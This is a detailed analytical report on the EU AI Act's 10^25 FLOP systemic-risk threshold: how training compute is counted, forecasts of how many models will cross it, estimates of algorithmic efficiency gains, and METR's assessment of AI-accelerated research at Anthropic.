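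The Commission gave more detailed reasons for a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which it uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list eight models, most with between 1 and 4 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission had first proposed a different number, based partly on models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. It then dropped several of those models because academics and non-profits had trained them only for research. Such evidence makes a threshold easier to defend, but the threshold still depends on which models the regulator considers typical.

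### A fixed number for a moving standard

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

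The legal standard changes as the most advanced models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The Commission states in the guidelines that it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could have been among the best in 2023 and be ordinary three years later. As the largest training runs grow, the threshold therefore covers more and more models that don't meet the legal definition of high-impact capabilities.

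A developer can argue that its model is one of these exceptions when it notifies the Commission. It must supply evidence, which should include benchmark results or, if the model is not finished, forecasts of them, "for example based on scaling analyses". The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

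Scaling laws thus have a direct legal use, and their forecasts don't always have to be very accurate. A developer whose model will be far behind the best only has to show that the gap is larger than the forecast's likely error. This is much harder for a model close to the frontier, because the link between loss and particular abilities is irregular.

### Estimating compute before training

Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan and reserve compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, they should notify the Commission then. If it is below, they should keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life, because later training can push the total over the threshold. The notification gives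 the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

Erben and colleagues think that developers usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that it will exceed the threshold. They point out that regulators can learn little about risk from such an early notice, since there is no trained model to examine. They recommend further submissions when training ends and when the model is final.

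The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples:

| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training existing models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
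| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from its outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed synthetic data experiments whose results the developer discards | No |

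If a pretraining run fails and the developer restarts from scratch, the failed run's compute would probably not count, because the run contributes only what the developer's staff learned from it. Erben and colleagues also recommended counting only the final run. But if the developer resumes from a checkpoint of the failed run, the compute used up to that checkpoint should count, because it contributed to the final model.

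Whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data was harder to settle. Erben and colleagues saw good reasons to leave it out, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can't easily tell which model produced it. But they acknowledged that the Act's preamble explicitly lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute. The Commission's distinction between private and public data follows the preamble without requiring developers to trace the origins of public data on the internet.

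Developers may use any method that they believe gives an estimate accurate to within 30%. They have to document their assumptions and count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters. The developer will use an earlier model of the same size to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training data, and will keep 1 trillion of them as part of a 15-trillion-token pretraining set. Generating text takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes about 6.

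| Stage | Calculation | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion | 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 5 trillion | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Generating 2 trillion tokens of answers for reinforcement learning | 2 × 100 billion × 2 trillion | 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Post-training updates on 0.5 trillion tokens | 6 × 100 billion × 0.5 trillion | 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
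| **Total** | | **1.07 × 10^25 FLOP** |

The developer would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, because the rule also counts discarded data. If it counted only the 1 trillion tokens that the developer kept, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold.

The guidelines also accept an estimate based on the number of chips, their running time and their actual speed. If the developer expects pretraining to take 31 days on 8,192 H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and to reach the 41% of peak that Meta achieved, this method gives 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1% less than the estimate from parameters and tokens. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring both estimates, because a large discrepancy could reveal a mistake or a false report.

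The 30% margin is much larger than either difference. An estimate of 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP with that margin covers true values from 7.5 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25. A developer could in good faith report just under 10^25 FLOP for a run that uses almost 1.3 × 10^25. This imprecision is tolerable in a rule meant to select models for closer examination, but it makes arguments about the threshold's exact position less important.

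Measuring the gradient noise scale would not improve the estimate, because neither method uses it and the developer has already chosen the number of tokens. It might help earlier, when the developer is estimating how many tokens the model needs to reach a target loss.

The noise scale is weak evidence for contesting the presumption of systemic risk. If the example's developer trained at the critical batch size, the 2018 trade-off formula implies that pretraining with very small batches could have reached the same loss with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could therefore argue that its total exaggerates the model's capabilities. But developers of the most advanced models could make the same argument, so it reveals little about how this model compares with theirs. Benchmark scores are better evidence, especially since the noise scale can be wrong by orders of magnitude for language models.

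### Modified models

When the original developer continues to train a model, the new compute counts toward the model's total. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission treats a change as significant if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model.

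The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission's guide figure for modifying it, a third of that compute, is about 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it and stay below the guide figure, although a new model trained with that much compute would be above the European threshold. If the company could neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original had used, the guide figure would be a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same modification would exceed it.

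The Commission can judge such cases individually, since the one-third figure is only indicative. It acknowledges that few modifications are likely to reach that figure at present. The more serious weakness is the rule's assumption that changing a model's capabilities takes a lot of compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, even though fine-tuning usually takes little compute by comparison.

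### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds as an initial filter because the alternatives are worse for that purpose. They agree that direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's capabilities track danger more closely, but these are harder to obtain. A regulator also can't test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. Developers can calculate compute cheaply before training, and they can't easily evade a threshold by using less compute, because that usually makes the model less capable.

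Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, rejected this approach in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). In a passage that Ansari quotes, Hooker called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thresholds written into law "shortsighted". One of Hooker's reasons was that a model can become more capable by using more compute when it answers questions, which does not add to its training total.

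Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had misdescribed the laws and the purpose of a threshold, which in their view is only to select models for closer evaluation. They accept that better algorithms weaken the relation between compute and risk, but expect this to happen gradually. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models in advance.

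This is a good answer to the objection that compute measures risk badly, since a crude filter can still be useful. It answers the objection about change less well, because if dangerous models increasingly fall below the threshold, evaluating the models above it will not reveal the problem. The Commission can designate smaller models, but this helps only if it learns about them in some other way.

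In later work with Erben and colleagues, Heim concedes more to the critics. They write that the correlation between pretraining compute and capabilities has weakened, and that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. They still consider compute the best measure available before deployment. They warn that compute-based governance would stop working if developers began to make large advances mainly by improving existing models with little extra compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025.

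They are also cautious about verification. Cloud companies have records that could confirm a developer's compute, but it is unclear whether the Act gives regulators the right to obtain them. Another proposal is to investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would use scaling laws for enforcement, but a better training recipe would look the same as a false report until someone investigated.

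### How many models will cross the threshold

In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP, and two had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, used these estimates from Epoch AI as a starting point for discussing future growth. They made their own forecasts in four steps:

1. **Project the total compute used for AI.** They assumed growth of about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of one analyst's 3.4-fold estimate and the 6.3-fold growth in historical training data.
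2. **Set aside the part used to train released models.** They assumed 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to research and to running models.
3. **Estimate the largest run.** Historically, it had usually taken between 10% and 50% of a year's training compute. They also allowed for lower shares, as they expected more developers to train very large models.
4. **Divide the remaining compute among smaller models.** They extrapolated the pattern in 296 models from 2017 to 2023 and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

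They repeated the calculation with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their results, including those for a threshold that moves with the largest training run.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

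The count for the moving threshold is stable because, in the past, each tenfold range of model size received roughly ten times as much total compute as the range below it, and so contained about as many models. If the largest run takes a share *s* of a year's training compute, this pattern implies roughly 2.3/*s* models within a factor of ten of it, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. A share of 15% gives about 15 models, and a share of 30% gives about 8. The count depends on the largest run's share, not on growth in total compute. With a fixed threshold, the range of sizes above it widens as the largest run grows, so each year adds more models above the threshold than the last.

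These figures are not forecasts of how many models the Act will cover. Some models will be available only outside the EU, and some above the threshold may not be general-purpose. Companies that modify existing models could add to the number. The data set includes only notable models, so the true count could be higher, particularly for thresholds far below the frontier.

It is hard to tell whether the forecast is on track. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports second-hand that Epoch AI's count of models above 10^25 FLOP had more than doubled to over 30, but Kumar and Manning had put the number at about 30 a year earlier. The two counts probably include different kinds of models, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that almost no models crossed the threshold in between. Erben and colleagues' own forecasts were also very uncertain, with intervals for three dates between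 August 2025 and August 2026 that extended from 25 models to 2,007.

The number of models matters because evaluating them takes skilled staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. If all 165 models in the median forecast needed evaluation at once, there would be between four and five models per staff member. The EU's code of practice gives developers a way to demonstrate compliance. The experts who drafted its safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties.

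### Whether to move the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do this through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without reopening the whole law, though the European Parliament and the member states can block it. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change the threshold but doesn't specify whether it should rise or fall.

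As of December 2026, the threshold is still 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the Act with amendments up to July 27, 2026, and its *Article 51* page shows none to that article. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of changes to the Act, kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2. Its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

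France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

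Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also wanted the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Neither threshold would have done that by the April 2025 counts, which put about 30 models above 10^25 and only two above 10^26. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would have excluded the largest Llama 3 model. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 81 models would still exceed the higher threshold by the end of 2028.

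A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute in the largest known run, would come closer to that goal and fit the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better. It would have been about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2023, half the number that lawmakers chose. But Erben and colleagues identify several drawbacks:

- Developers would find it harder to plan, because a competitor's run could move the threshold.
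- Leading companies could reveal or withhold information about their runs to influence it.
- It would not respond to better algorithms. If the largest run stayed the same size while training became more efficient, the threshold would stay put and the models below it would improve.

Using the trend across many large runs, instead of the single largest run, would make manipulation harder. Erben and colleagues propose reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how capable recent models are and how much algorithms have improved. Since large runs take two to six months, they suggest publishing the likely range of future thresholds so that a change does not surprise developers partway through training. If compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, a threshold has to allow for compute roughly doubling between reviews.

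They would lower the threshold only as a last resort, even if smaller models became as capable as earlier frontier models, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models. This is reasonable if the aim is to examine the newest models. But to examine every model above a given level of danger, the regulator has to lower the threshold as algorithms improve, and so needs to know how quickly they are improving.

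## Measurements of how fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in training recipes that lets a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers express it as a ratio. If last year's recipe needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of performance and this year's needs 2 × 10^24, the gain is threefold. Effective compute is the amount the older recipe would have needed to match the newer run, so this year's run has an effective compute of 6 × 10^24 FLOP by last year's standard.

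Researchers estimate the ratio either from historical records or by experiment. Historical records include large models, but newer models usually had both better recipes and more compute, so it is hard to tell which improved them. In an experiment, researchers can train models with an old recipe and a new one using equal compute, but few can afford to do this except with small models.

### The record from 2012 to 2023

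The best-known historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 400 language models, of which 231 had a known date, size, amount of training data and perplexity on one of the standard test texts, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They then adapted DeepMind's formula for loss, treating better recipes as if they enlarged the model and its data set:

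effective parameters = P × e^(pY)

effective tokens = T × e^(qY)

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and p and q are the yearly rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, effective compute grows at the rate p + q and doubles every ln 2/(p + q) years.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given perplexity halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). Pooling the ten best versions gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

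At this rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. The compute developers used grew about a million-fold over the same period. Ho and colleagues treat the 22,000-fold figure with caution because nothing in their data directly shows a gain that large. Their method also can't separate better data from better use of the same data, and it leaves out post-training.

### An estimate from benchmark scores

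Perplexity on Wikipedia text is weak evidence of whether a model can write software. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Few models had been tested on the same benchmarks, so they estimated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on a single scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

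They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. Estimating k required models of different sizes built with the same recipe. Only three families, all from Meta and with four models each, had enough data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

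The result depends heavily on which family supplies k:

| Model family | k | Yearly efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

A small change in k has a large effect because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

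Sixfold is therefore a central value in a range from no progress to 50-fold. It is near the top of the 2024 study's interval, but the two estimates measure different things. Benchmark scores come from finished models, so they can reflect better post-training as well as better pretraining.

### Gains that grow with scale

Both estimates assume that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They first removed individual improvements from a small Transformer, such as its optimizer or its method of encoding word positions, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

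The improvements also overlapped. If their separate gains had multiplied, a modern Transformer would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Including published estimates of the gains from mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers raised the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. The advantage grows with compute when two recipes have different scaling exponents. If the part of the loss above the floor falls as C^−α with the old recipe and as C^−β with the new one, where C is compute and β is larger than α, then the efficiency gain at equal loss grows as C^(1 − α/β). When β is a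 quarter larger than α, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it about four times larger.

A Transformer with the main improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as one without them, so those improvements saved about the same proportion at every size tested. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute budgets, Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gains since 2012 to:

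- **The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers:** 352-fold.
- **DeepMind's correction to the division of compute between parameters and tokens:** 3.7-fold.
- **Everything else they counted:** 2.6-fold.

The product is about 3,360, or a factor of 2.1 a year. The extrapolation is long, and the paper acknowledges that it is sensitive to the LSTM's exponent and that more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results.

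Their result implies that measured progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. If developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers and invented nothing new, these models would become about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, because the gap widens as training runs grow. But they would always be twice as efficient as dense Transformers, so yearly progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

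For a threshold set in 2023, the relevant baseline is how developers trained models in 2023. They were already using Transformers, and DeepMind had published its correction the year before, so neither change can reduce the compute for a 2023 capability again. A historical average that includes both changes helps predict later progress only if changes of that size keep happening.

### Better data or better models

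Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separately measured progress from model recipes and progress from data, which the historical studies combine. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a publicly known model recipe and a public data set typical of that year. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, and the data from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered scrape of the web. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and data with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different data sets aren't comparable, so they compared the models' average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier.

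At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data improved efficiency 12.0-fold and the newer model recipes improved it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

These runs used a millionth of the European threshold's compute, and Patel and Han give reasons why neither figure may hold for large models. The gain from data could shrink with scale, because poor text does less harm to a large model, which has more capacity. A large model also needs far more text, so a developer who filters strictly would have to repeat the same documents dozens of times, which makes the model worse. The gain from model recipes could grow with scale, since many of the inventions of those years stopped large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Runs of 10^19 FLOP rarely have those problems, so the benefit of solving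 them can't be measured at that scale.

Gundlach and colleagues are also more cautious about the effect of data. They cite a study with runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most historical web data sets were within a factor of three of one another. Nobody has published an equivalent comparison at 10^25 FLOP, the scale that matters most for the European law, where each run would cost tens of millions of dollars.

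### How quickly a threshold erodes

If efficiency grows g-fold a year, a capability that needs compute C today will need C/g^t after t years. The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, which takes

t = ln 10 / ln g years

This is 2.1 years at threefold a year and 1.3 years at sixfold. The table applies the formula to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set at the end of 2023, when European lawmakers agreed on theirs.

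| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small runs, data and model recipes combined | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Perplexity of 231 models | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Round figure | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
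| Benchmark scores of 179 models | 6-fold | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |

By every central estimate, a developer could now match a 2023 model at the threshold with less than a sixth of the compute. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, because an error in the yearly rate compounds. Taken literally, the bottom row implies that a developer could reproduce a model of GPT-4's generation with about a seventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3, which is hard to believe. Ho and colleagues warned against this kind of inference in their 2024 study, saying they had no compelling evidence that modern methods let extremely small models match much larger ones.

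The formula treats g as the same at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how much depends on this, using invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. There are two ways to calculate the efficiency gain:

1. **At the new scale.** The company estimates that the 2025 recipe would need 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The new recipe needed 3 × 10^25, so the gain is 3.3-fold.
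2. **At the old scale.** The company trains a smaller model with the 2026 recipe and 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

Davidson guesses that companies use the first calculation. The second is more appropriate for that analysis, which is about whether AI could improve itself explosively without more computing power. Davidson thinks the difference is probably small, since companies are likely to measure progress every few months, before their runs have grown much.

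The second calculation is also closer to what a regulator needs. Someone reproducing a 2023 capability uses a smaller run than the original, and each new improvement applies to a run that earlier improvements have already shrunk. Frontier developers apply the same improvements to runs that keep growing. If gains increase with scale, a rate measured at the frontier will overstate how fast the compute needed for old capabilities falls below a fixed threshold. In Davidson's example, a tenfold reduction in compute would take 1.9 years at the first rate and 2.5 years at the second.

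### Two drifts in opposite directions

As training runs grow, a fixed threshold like the European Union's covers more and more outdated models. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let developers train capable models with less compute and stay below the threshold.

Raising the threshold removes outdated models from its scope but also exempts more of the efficient ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but their forecast is based only on FLOP, so it can't show how many capable models will be below the threshold.

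Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how efficiency affects developers with different budgets. In their model, hardware prices determine how many operations a developer can buy, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. When either improves, a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect), and all developers, rich or poor, can get better performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

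If the compute needed falls threefold a year, both effects are large for the European threshold. Matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. At September 2026 rental prices, that is about $850,000 of chip time instead of $23 million. A developer who stays just under 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would get the performance of a 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP run from 2023, which is more than five times the compute of Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year.

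Because of the performance effect, the companies that spend the most usually stay ahead and discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing these companies can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. They want governments to prepare defences before these capabilities spread.

The erosion formula gives the length of that period. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present capability in about 3.2 years, or 2.2 years if they improve sixfold. Chip rental prices rose for much of 2026, which would lengthen both periods. If the leader publishes its model's parameters, other developers get the capability immediately.

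The calculation also assumes that everyone learns of better algorithms at the same time, but Pilz and colleagues observe that leading companies increasingly keep theirs secret. Covenant-72B, the 2026 model trained over the internet, roughly matched Llama 2 from 2023 with a little over half the compute. If efficiency had improved threefold each year, it would have needed less than a tenth. The fastest estimates probably describe a few leading companies better than they describe the small developers a regulator might worry about missing.

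### Faster progress at Anthropic

The studies so far cover periods that ended by late 2025. In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

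METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast plausible. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9.

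Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that part of the acceleration is an artefact, and the second that the index understates how good Anthropic's models are compared with others.

Ho and colleagues (2025) found that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as quickly after April 2024 as before. This finding is suggestive at best, because their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Still, METR's comparison period falls almost entirely after the apparent speed-up, which makes another doubling of the pace more striking.

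Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. That is plausible, and it supports Pilz and colleagues' point about secrecy. But a regulator with only the public version would have to rely mainly on the index and on METR's judgement.

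Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is below half once one counts the extra compute that Anthropic would have had good reason to give its faster researchers. That analysis treats software progress as dependent on both labour and the compute used for experiments. The dispute matters for thresholds because the European guidelines don't count exploratory research, so compute spent on finding better training methods can erode the threshold faster without adding to any model's total.

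### What this means for an annual review

If overall progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress must more than double, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. To double the total, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before if they had contributed half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they had contributed two-thirds. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that the increase is two to three times.

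Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress squares the yearly gain, because two years of progress then fit into one. A threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. The table shows how far the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall between two annual reviews.

| Earlier yearly gain | No acceleration | Twice the rate | Three times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 2.1 | 4.4 | 9.3 |
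| 3-fold | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 6-fold | 6 | 36 | 216 |

The largest figures probably don't describe any real threshold. They combine a high estimate for the whole field with an acceleration at one company on tasks with clear answers, and they assume that every gain works equally well in much smaller runs. But the middle row's figure at twice the rate is plausible for a leading developer, and it would cause problems for a yearly schedule.

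Suppose a regulator reviews its threshold once a year and wants to cover every model above some level of capability until the next review. It has to set the threshold low enough to allow for a year of progress. If algorithms reduce the compute needed threefold a year, the threshold has to be a third of the compute needed on the day of the review. If they reduce it ninefold, the threshold has to be a ninth, and will at first cover many models well below the intended level. If the regulator allows for a threefold reduction and the actual reduction is ninefold, the threshold will be three times too high by the end of the year. At the ninefold rate, reviewing every six months, as the Commission's experts proposed, would reduce the necessary margin from ninefold to threefold.

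More frequent reviews help only if the regulator notices the change in pace. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, benchmark scores revealed a doubling of the pace within two or three months under moderate noise, fast enough to prompt an early review despite false alarms. Company reports may reveal changes more slowly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

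## How reinforcement learning, distillation and inference change what compute measures

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models with nearly the same pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. The comparison used Anthropic's losses and those Pachocki published for OpenAI two weeks earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The figures below come from a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

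| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so losses are comparable only within a company. The scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so scores are also best compared within a company.

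OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. For o3, OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning, and the model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Ranking the two newer models by loss would therefore put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, even though o3 is more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

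This is not a controlled experiment. Part of the o-series models' lead comes from the compute they spend reasoning at length before they answer each question. GPT-4.5 apparently never had the same reasoning training, and might have beaten o3 if it had. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) supports that guess. It reports that when models got the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with lower pretraining loss did better afterwards. The correlation between pretraining loss and later performance was between −0.93 and −0.99, and was strongest with the most reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss is therefore still useful for comparing models with similar post-training, but of little use when their post-training differs.

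Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight reasoning models improve over time even when their pretraining loss stays the same. At constant loss, their index scores rose about half as fast as the best scores among such models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers neatly to the leading companies' private models.

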